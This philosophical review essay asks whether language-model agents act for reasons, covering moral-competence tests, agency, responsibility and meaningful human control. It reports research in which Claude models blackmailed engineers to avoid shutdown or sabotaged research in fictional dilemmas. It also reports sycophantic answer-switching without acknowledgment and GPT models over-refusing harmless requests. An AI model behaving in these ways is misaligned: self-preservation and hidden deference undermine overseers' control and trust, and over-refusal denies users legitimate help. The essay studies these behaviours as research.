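In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar draws a similar distinction between analytical competence, which is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical competence, which is being disposed to take them. Most tests of moral reasoning have measured neither very directly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical abilities between 2020 and 2025, and tallied what they tested.

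| What the papers tested | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Justifications for the verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the justification really grounded the verdict | 0 |

Almost all the papers also used short cases that pointed out the morally relevant features, which Snoswell and his co-authors compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. They argue that matching a majority's verdict is a poor standard because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions. A reasonable agent should instead reach acceptable verdicts, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. They add that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in other cases, which applies the test of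 changing one reason at a time to morality.

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing models' moral competence, meaning whether they give appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. Tests of performance check only whether the answers are appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that such tests face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments. The roadmap recommends asking questions that models cannot answer from memory and varying both relevant and irrelevant details. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, gives examples from the work of Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Some models have done badly when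 irrelevant details were varied, giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or let them answer briefly in their own words.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) used only twelve cases to score separate steps of moral reasoning, including finding the relevant features, weighing them and noticing when information is missing. Lazar reports that judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's, but that the models did worse when the cases contained a lot of irrelevant detail. A later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), found that irrelevant detail changed how many features eight models listed but not what the features were about. This is good evidence that models can recognise moral considerations in written cases, but it does not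 show that the considerations they list would change what they do.

In another experiment that Lazar describes, he and two colleagues varied the strength of a reason. They wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better option than the one before. (An imagined example is a donation that helps more people at each step.) The models put the statements in the right order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should choose the statement more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had only been pre-trained. The failures resemble those of the erratic delivery agent, which rejects a five-hour delay as too long but accepts a six-hour one. The models could usually identify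 the stronger reason, but did not always give it more weight when choosing.

Lazar's group also tested whether models can tell when a rule doesn't deserve to be obeyed. They wrote cases in which someone wants help getting around an unjust, illegitimate or absurd rule and where helping would harm no one, along with control cases in which the model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both, and Grok helped in many cases where it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of case. Both kinds are needed to test whether a model responds to what is wrong with a request or merely to the fact that a rule forbids it, because a model that always refuses gets every control case right.

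May does not think current systems are morally competent, while Lazar thinks they are closer to some parts of moral competence than most people believe. Their views are compatible because Lazar's evidence mostly concerns recognising and weighing considerations, and May requires that these considerations produce the answer.

### Arguments and pressure

An agent that responds to reasons should sometimes change its mind when someone gives it a good argument, but not because someone keeps insisting. Young's experiment included hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, known as *sycophancy*. When these hints changed an answer, the models acknowledged them in only 53.9 per cent of cases. Earlier work cited by Young found that five leading assistants consistently moved towards answers that users suggested.

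If an expert thinks the answer is B, that is some evidence for B, and a model could reasonably change its answer and say why. But in nearly half the cases the models switched without acknowledging the opinion. This is suspicious because whatever other considerations they offered had not been enough to produce that answer before the models saw the opinion.

Lazar reports a more hopeful example from preparing the study of unjust rules, when he asked models to help with such cases. OpenAI's Codex refused. Claude expressed reluctance and explained why, then dropped its objections when he addressed them. This is consistent with yielding to an argument, but an anecdote cannot show whether a bad argument of the same length would have worked too.

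An experimenter could test whether a model responds to reasons or to persistence by varying the two separately. Suppose the delivery agent refuses to send a parcel because the battery inside is a fire risk. In one copy of the run, the owner replies that the battery is a plastic model with no charge. In another, he replies that the parcel is blue. In a third, he repeats his request three times and says he is losing patience. If the agent responds to the reason for its refusal, the first reply should change its decision far more often than the other two. A model that changes its decision equally often in all three is yielding to persistence, even if it then writes a good justification.

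### Training with reasons and training with examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied whether training a model with reasons gives better results than training it on the right behaviour alone. They did so after finding that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different sets of text and measured how often each version misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

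| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values well | about 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training a model on examples of good behaviour without good explanations helped only a little, although the examples closely resembled the test. Training on advice to users facing dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the AI giving the advice faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

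We would expect this if the model had learned something general about the reasons. A person who understands why blackmail is wrong can advise a friend against it and refrain from it herself. But the explanations were not the only difference. The best advice came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have taught the model more clearly what character it should play.

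This alternative is hard to dismiss because, in one dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. An AI's name is not a reason to sabotage research or to refrain from sabotaging it. The researchers think that when the AI had another name, the model partly reverted to what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories.

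Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model gives the user, and they had turned off its private chain of thought. So the experiment shows that explanations in the training data improve behaviour, but not that the trained model acts because of the considerations it cites. One could test that by changing the dilemma so that the usual objection no longer applies. If the model normally refuses to pass on an engineer's private message because he would not want it shared, it should be willing to pass it on when he has asked it to. A model that had learned only to avoid such situations would still refuse.

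Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and his co-authors saw this when they trained directly on cases like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice data worked better, but training with reasons may not always do so. A delivery agent that had learned why a burning battery is dangerous should also hesitate over a leaking can of petrol, even if it had never encountered one in training.

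## What reason-guided intention would show about agency and responsibility

Suppose the delivery agent passes every test an experimenter can devise. It drops its plan to use the night train because the railway has cancelled the service, gives up the delivery because the recipient no longer wants the parcel, and refuses a leaking can of petrol although it has never come across one before. We would have good evidence that it forms and drops intentions for reasons. That evidence would not settle whether anyone could sensibly blame the agent if it later accepted a parcel that burned down a depot. Some philosophers think a machine would first need a first-person perspective, commitments of its own or consciousness.

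### Five dimensions of agency

One might at least conclude that such a machine is an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, would find this uninformative, because one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** A system has this to a minimal degree if crediting it with goals helps people to predict, explain or control what it does. A bacterium and a chess program qualify, but a pocket calculator does not.
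- **Autonomy.** The system starts acting without someone setting it off. It is more autonomous if it relies on what it has learned and less on what its designer put in.
- **Efficacy.** It changes the world without needing a person to carry out its decisions.
- **Planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and has learned that some outcomes are worth bringing about for the sake of later ones.
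- **Acting for reasons.** It has beliefs, and it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung calls the last dimension "intentionality", though he doesn't mean aboutness. A system needs some goal-directedness to score on any of the other four dimensions, which are otherwise independent. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, lacks efficacy but may score highly on everything else.

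Dung points out that a language model without tools lacks both autonomy and efficacy. He does not discuss the three systems in the table, but his criteria suggest roughly these positions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Belief-desire-intention program | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal: it keeps a room at a set temperature | higher, if it compares outcomes before choosing | higher, if its choices change when an outcome loses its value |
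| Autonomy | starts by itself, learns nothing | starts by itself, relies on a programmer's plans | works for long periods after one instruction, mostly from what it learned in training |
| Efficacy | switches the heating on directly | books directly | books directly, through its tools |
| Planning | none | none, if a programmer supplied every link between means and end | some, over periods that depend partly on its notes |
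| Acting for reasons | none | perhaps simple beliefs, but no reflection | can write about its reasons, which may or may not affect what it does |

Dung requires planning to be learned, so, oddly, a program built to plan scores nothing for planning. But he already counts reliance on a designer's knowledge against a system's autonomy, so he penalizes the program twice for the same fact. It would be better to say that the program plans well using knowledge its designer supplied.

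The first row matters most for the delivery agent. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system works out what its actions would lead to and how good that would be, from habit, in which it has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Psychologists test for the difference in animals by making an outcome worthless. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then comes to dislike the food, it should immediately press less if it was acting for the food. If it was acting from habit, it will keep pressing until it learns that pressing is no longer rewarding. The recipient's message makes a delivery worthless in the same way. A system that had only learned to book vans after cancellations would book one anyway, unless its training had included messages like hers.

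Patrick Butlin thinks that a reinforcement learner with goal-directed control already acts for reasons, because it represents facts that favour its actions and acts on those facts. Dung objects that the calculations behind this control might take place where the system can't reflect on them, as the brain's calculations do when someone moves a hand. He therefore adds the ability to reflect, but he claims only that beliefs and reflection together are sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether there are simpler ways to do it. He is wise to leave this open, since a footballer in the middle of a dribble acts for reasons without reflecting on them.

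Dung also considers, more tentatively, what would follow from a high score. Some philosophers hold that a being's interests begin to matter morally when it can reflect on them and endorse them, even if it feels nothing. Autonomy, efficacy and planning would all make a system more dangerous by making it easier for the system to gain power against people's wishes. The effect of acting for reasons is less clear, because a system that can revise its goals is harder to predict but might also reconsider a dangerous goal and drop it.

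### Whether intending requires a first-person perspective

Dung's account allows for unconscious agents with no sense of self. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that no machine could be an agent at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, states her argument in this strengthened form:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
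3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

The second premise comes from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. A dispatcher may know that the person on duty tonight has to book a van, and do nothing because she has forgotten that she is on duty.

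Baker supports the third premise by saying that a machine only applies rules to the information it receives. All of that information is third-personal, like "the person on duty has to book a van", and no amount of it entails "I have to book a van".

Berkich rejects the second premise. On Davidson's account, someone acts with an intention if a pro attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way, and this condition does not include the word "I". Baker could answer that the belief must still be about oneself, since the agent believes that by doing A *she* will achieve B. Berkich replies that a system can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself as "I". Such a belief requires only self-representation, which is much easier to build than self-consciousness.

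He adds the example of a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would probably eat him. This is not quite fair to Castañeda, who required only a *disposition* to have such thoughts, and having a disposition takes no time. Baker's later work contains a better example, in which a dog wants a bone, remembers where it is buried and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view, because it is automatically at the centre of its world, but it needs no concept of itself. Baker called this a rudimentary first-person perspective and thought it enough for minimal agency. She reserved the robust first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, for persons.

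Berkich also thinks Baker's third premise depends on an outdated picture of programming, in which a machine is like a wind-up toy car that follows a route fixed by the notches on a plastic disk. Machines can also gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and write programs that nobody foresaw. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers made their own maps and compared routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

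These examples show that a machine's information need not come from its programmer, but not that any of it is first-personal, since a rover's map could be as impersonal as a printed one. To have first-personal information, the rover must connect a description to its own conduct, which the dispatcher failed to do when she forgot that she was on duty. An experimenter can test for this connection by giving twenty copies of the delivery agent a shared file and writing in it that the agent handling order 47 must cancel its booking. If only that agent cancels, and only the new handler cancels when the experimenter swaps order 47 with another copy's order, each copy has correctly worked out whether it is the agent described.

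Baker could reply that this is still not self-consciousness, and she may be right. But the dispatcher failed to book the van because she didn't connect the duty with herself, and the agent handling order 47 made that connection. Anyone who thinks forming an intention requires more than this has to argue for the extra requirement.

Baker concluded that if machines have no intentions, they can't be malevolent, make promises or lie, since lying involves an intention to deceive. Anyone who grants the delivery agent intentions can no longer use this argument to show that it can't lie to a customer.

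### Commitments that belong to the agent

If the agent can make a promise, one can ask whether it could be to blame for breaking it. Keshet argues that systems built on present language models could not:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.
2. To bear commitments, an agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
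3. Language models meet neither condition.
4. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He supports the first premise by comparing a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, because only his behaviour expresses a commitment that he can answer for. "Commitment" here means more than a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. Someone committed to keeping a promise can recognise that she has failed to keep it, and can stand by the promise or repudiate it. Keshet regards this kind of agency as the only free will that responsibility requires.

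A defender of machines can challenge both halves of the third premise. One half is the objection from borrowed meaning, which does not clearly work against states that guide a system whether or not anyone interprets them. The other is the claim that a language model has no unified standpoint from which to own what it does. Keshet's example is a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

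His example works partly because the two conversations share no memory. Suppose instead that the delivery agent keeps a lasting record. On Monday it promises to phone a recipient before the van arrives, and it records the promise. On Tuesday a new run of the model loads the record, and the owner asks it to save time by skipping all calls. The agent could object that it has promised to make one. If it skipped the call by mistake, it could discover this on Wednesday, apologise and phone before the next delivery.

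Such behaviour would meet much of Keshet's description, though a diary can also preserve a promise without being committed to anything. To find out whether the agent treats the promise as its own, an experimenter could change the record to attribute the promise to another firm's agent. The agent might still pass the information on, but it should no longer apologise for a missed call or treat itself as obliged to telephone. The experimenter could also add a good reason to break the promise, such as a message that the recipient's baby is asleep. An agent that understood its commitment would take the message into account without disregarding the promise, perhaps by sending a text instead.

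Lasting memory removes one obstacle to an agent owning its commitments, but someone else may be able to erase that memory. If the agent's owner deletes the record of a promise, nothing that remains can acknowledge breaking it. People also forget their promises, but others can remind them, and they usually can't escape blame by arranging to forget. An agent whose memory someone else can edit is a poor candidate for blame, even if it regarded the promise as its own while the record existed.

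In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reach the related conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, a customer who stays at home because of the agent's message that the van will come at six is relying on the firm. One could object that the agent's good record gives her a reason to believe the message even if nobody accepts responsibility for it. But the message would then be only evidence, as a dark sky is evidence of rain. If the van doesn't come, she can complain that the firm broke its word, which she couldn't do if the message were only evidence.

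Keshet accepts that some theories of free will require only the right kind of responsiveness to reasons, but argues that language models "do not evaluate reasons" because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This looks like the redescription fallacy again, because how a system learned does not settle whether it now responds to reasons.

### Moral agency without experience

Even an agent that owned its promises might feel nothing when it broke them. Many philosophers think this would disqualify it as a moral agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Their reasoning can take the following form:

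1. A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why actions are right or wrong.
2. At least one of these abilities requires phenomenal consciousness.
3. Machines have no phenomenal consciousness.
4. So machines cannot be moral agents.

Semler grants the third premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second, taking one ability at a time. She argues that intentional action can be unconscious because beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything.

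The concept of pain is a harder case, since it seems to include how pain feels. Semler replies that we use another concept of pain when we think about other people. An unconscious agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is usually bad, and this is enough to know what it owes them. Raffaele Rodogno objects that someone without moral emotions would not fully grasp what "wrong" means, just as a blind person with a device for detecting colours could use the word "red" well but would not grasp its links with moods such as calmness. Semler thinks this sets the standard too high, because someone can have a concept while missing some of its connections.

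Semler divides responding to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, recognising it as a reason and changing one's decision accordingly. In her example, Aleks has a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slow way that would hurt no one. He needs to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick way and take the slow one. Carissa Véliz holds that a moral agent must also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, but points out that we sometimes decide against our feelings or without any. If we learned that someone's good decisions had involved no feelings, we wouldn't conclude that they had been unresponsive to reasons.

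Semler's case is weakest on understanding. She adopts Alison Hills's view that someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and apply it to similar cases, none of which seems to require experience. Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what it does to others. Semler answers that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine being one. But we have all felt pain of some kind, so the example doesn't show what a being that had never felt anything could understand.

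Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes that her opponents bear the burden of proof and must explain what a little experience adds to knowing that pain is bad, why it is bad and how to prevent it. They could answer that experience gives a sense of *how* bad pain is. The delivery agent has to weigh a burn against a late parcel, and it would have to learn how much weight to give the burn from what people say and do. But people also have to weigh injuries they have never suffered.

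Removing this obstacle in principle does not make current systems moral agents. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally. The claim that they lack mental states is now harder to defend, given the evidence that language models represent the world and use what they represent. She also holds that these systems have only minimal moral competence, and that handing moral decisions to them is wrong even when their answers are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour.

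Semler usefully distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be morally responsible for them. A machine could belong only to the first group. If so, it might be a mistake to blame the delivery agent even if it acted wrongly in accepting the battery.

### Free will as the best explanation

Blame is also usually thought to require free will. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine could have it, and that nobody needs to look for anything mysterious to find out. His argument is short:

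1. A system has free will if and only if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions.
2. We have good reason to think that a system meets these conditions if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them.
3. The best explanations of some AI systems may treat them in this way.
4. So we may have good reason to think that some AI systems have free will.

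List uses "causal control" to mean that an agent's intentions and other such states make the difference to what it does. Suppose he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had intended to in slightly different circumstances, it would still have gone up. The exact state of his neurons explains the vote less well, because he would also have voted yes in many other neural states.

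List uses the same idea to explain how a deterministic machine could have alternatives. Suppose that at noon the delivery agent is comparing the train with the van. Many exact states of its computer chips fit this description. Each state leads to a single outcome, some to the train and others to the van, so the description "comparing the train with the van" leaves both open. List holds that choices belong at this higher level, where we explain what agents do. A critic may object that both outcomes seem possible only because the description leaves out details. List replies that the detailed description is not a better account of the same choice, since it no longer includes options or choosing.

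The test is meant to exclude simple machines. One can describe a thermostat as wanting a warm room and choosing to turn on the heating, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good. List reaches the same conclusion about a chess computer. He thinks a more complex system could have free will if it were practically impossible to explain its behavior without referring to its intentions. But the intentional explanation also has to be a good one. Complexity alone can't be enough, because nobody can explain a storm molecule by molecule, and a storm doesn't make choices.

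List sees the demand for explainable AI as a reason to build systems whose beliefs and goals make sense of their behaviour. But explaining a decision by the decision-maker's reasons requires assuming that it has recognisable concerns and beliefs. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that opaque models and the usual methods for explaining them do not satisfy this assumption. It recommends causal explanations instead, because users may rely too much on a system if they think they have been given its reasons. List could accept this about many systems, since he asks for the best explanation, even if it is not the most comfortable.

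List's account adds two requirements to reasons-responsiveness. The agent's own intentions must make the difference, which rules out a program that changes its plan only because of an unreadable character. The agent must also have alternatives, which Fischer and Ravizza don't require. Because of the chip in his brain, Frankfurt's voter Jones seems to have made no free choice on List's definition.

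In another way, List's account requires less. An agent that cared only about price could, in his sense, choose freely among carriers while taking no account of fire risk. He therefore treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought.

### Whose reasons a machine should follow

While it remains doubtful that machines can answer for what they do, designers want to make sure that some person can. Lawyers and philosophers worry about *responsibility gaps*, in which an autonomous system does harm and no one is responsible. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for avoiding such gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022) explains and revises. Together they define *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons:

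- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system has the right abilities for that role and is adequately aware of her responsibility.

The tracking condition borrows from Fischer and Ravizza, but the system must respond to someone else's reasons. Veluwenkamp observes that "reasons" is ambiguous here between motivating and normative reasons. Later authors describe a self-driving car that steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, wants to get home, and plans to sleep early and do well at work the next day. These are intentions and plans, so the car would be tracking what motivates the driver. But a motivating reason can rest on a mistake, in which case the driver may have no normative reason to turn.

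Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control should track normative reasons. Theories of responsibility use responsiveness to reasons to explain why people under hypnosis, or with an irresistible addiction, are not in control. Such people still act on motivating reasons. An addict takes the drug because she wants it and believes it will satisfy her, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

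Suppose the delivery agent's owner wants to send a parcel tonight because she thinks it contains a toy, but the agent has a scan that shows a damaged battery inside. An agent that tracked her motivating reasons would send the parcel, while one that tracked her normative reasons would hold it back, because the battery could start a fire and she has reason to avoid that.

A system can meet the tracking condition without acting on its own judgment. Tracking is a relation between what a system does and the reasons that apply to certain people. A scanner that locks the gate whenever it detects a battery tracks one of the owner's normative reasons, but it doesn't conclude anything. To act on its own judgment, a system must evaluate those reasons and form or drop its intention because of that evaluation. An agent with excellent judgment might also fail the tracking condition if it judged well about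 its own aims but those aims were not the owner's.

Still, the two are closer on Veluwenkamp's reading. To look past what its owner believes and wants, a system in an unfamiliar situation has to work out which facts are reasons for her. It may then refuse her instruction on the basis of her own reasons, and she could fairly ask in what sense she is in control. A sensible design would have the agent show her the scan before it decides anything. If she then changes her mind, her motivating reasons will match her normative ones and the conflict will disappear.

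Veluwenkamp raises another difficulty with using the tracking condition to find out who is responsible. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason to bring about the most happiness. If that is right, the operator's reasons are also the designer's, and knowing which reasons the system tracked doesn't tell us whether the operator or the designer had control. One could deny that reasons are shared in this way, or go back to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people. Veluwenkamp prefers to decide who is responsible by the tracing condition alone, and on this view a machine could respond perfectly to every relevant reason and still need a person who can answer for it.

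### Writing the reasons down

Some researchers want to build the relevant reasons into a system explicitly. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, calls this *reason alignment*. Like outcome alignment, it aims to make an agent do the right thing, but also to make it do so in permissible ways and for the right reasons, with rules that let people check whether it complies.

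*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty for this purpose. Its basis is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is a set of facts, D is a set of default rules and < ranks some rules above others. A default rule X → Y treats X as a reason for Y, and other rules can defeat it. Suppose the delivery agent has two facts, that the recipient doesn't want the parcel and that the parcel contains court papers due by morning, along with these rules:

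- δ₁: the recipient doesn't want the parcel → do not deliver it
- δ₂: the parcel contains court papers that are due → deliver it
- δ₁ < δ₂, so the rule about court papers has priority

The facts trigger both rules, but the rules' conclusions conflict. Because δ₂ ranks higher, it defeats δ₁, and the agent ought to deliver the parcel. In Horty's terms, {δ₂} is a *proper scenario*, a set that contains exactly the rules that are binding if the agent adopts that set. Neither {δ₁} nor the empty set meets this condition. If the court extended the deadline, the facts would no longer trigger δ₂, and the agent ought to give up the delivery.

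This improves on Cohen and Levesque's single escape condition, which no other consideration could outweigh. It also avoids a problem with written chains of thought, which may give reasons made up after the decision. If the agent acts on this calculation, the rule it cites is the one that produced its decision.

The agent doesn't judge whether court papers should outrank a recipient's wishes, because someone has already ranked them. It also can't respond to a reason that nobody wrote down. A language model could help by recognising that an oddly worded letter is a court summons, or by suggesting a rule about damaged batteries for a person to approve. If nobody adds such a rule, the agent will accept a damaged battery, and the people who chose its rules will be responsible for any fire it causes.
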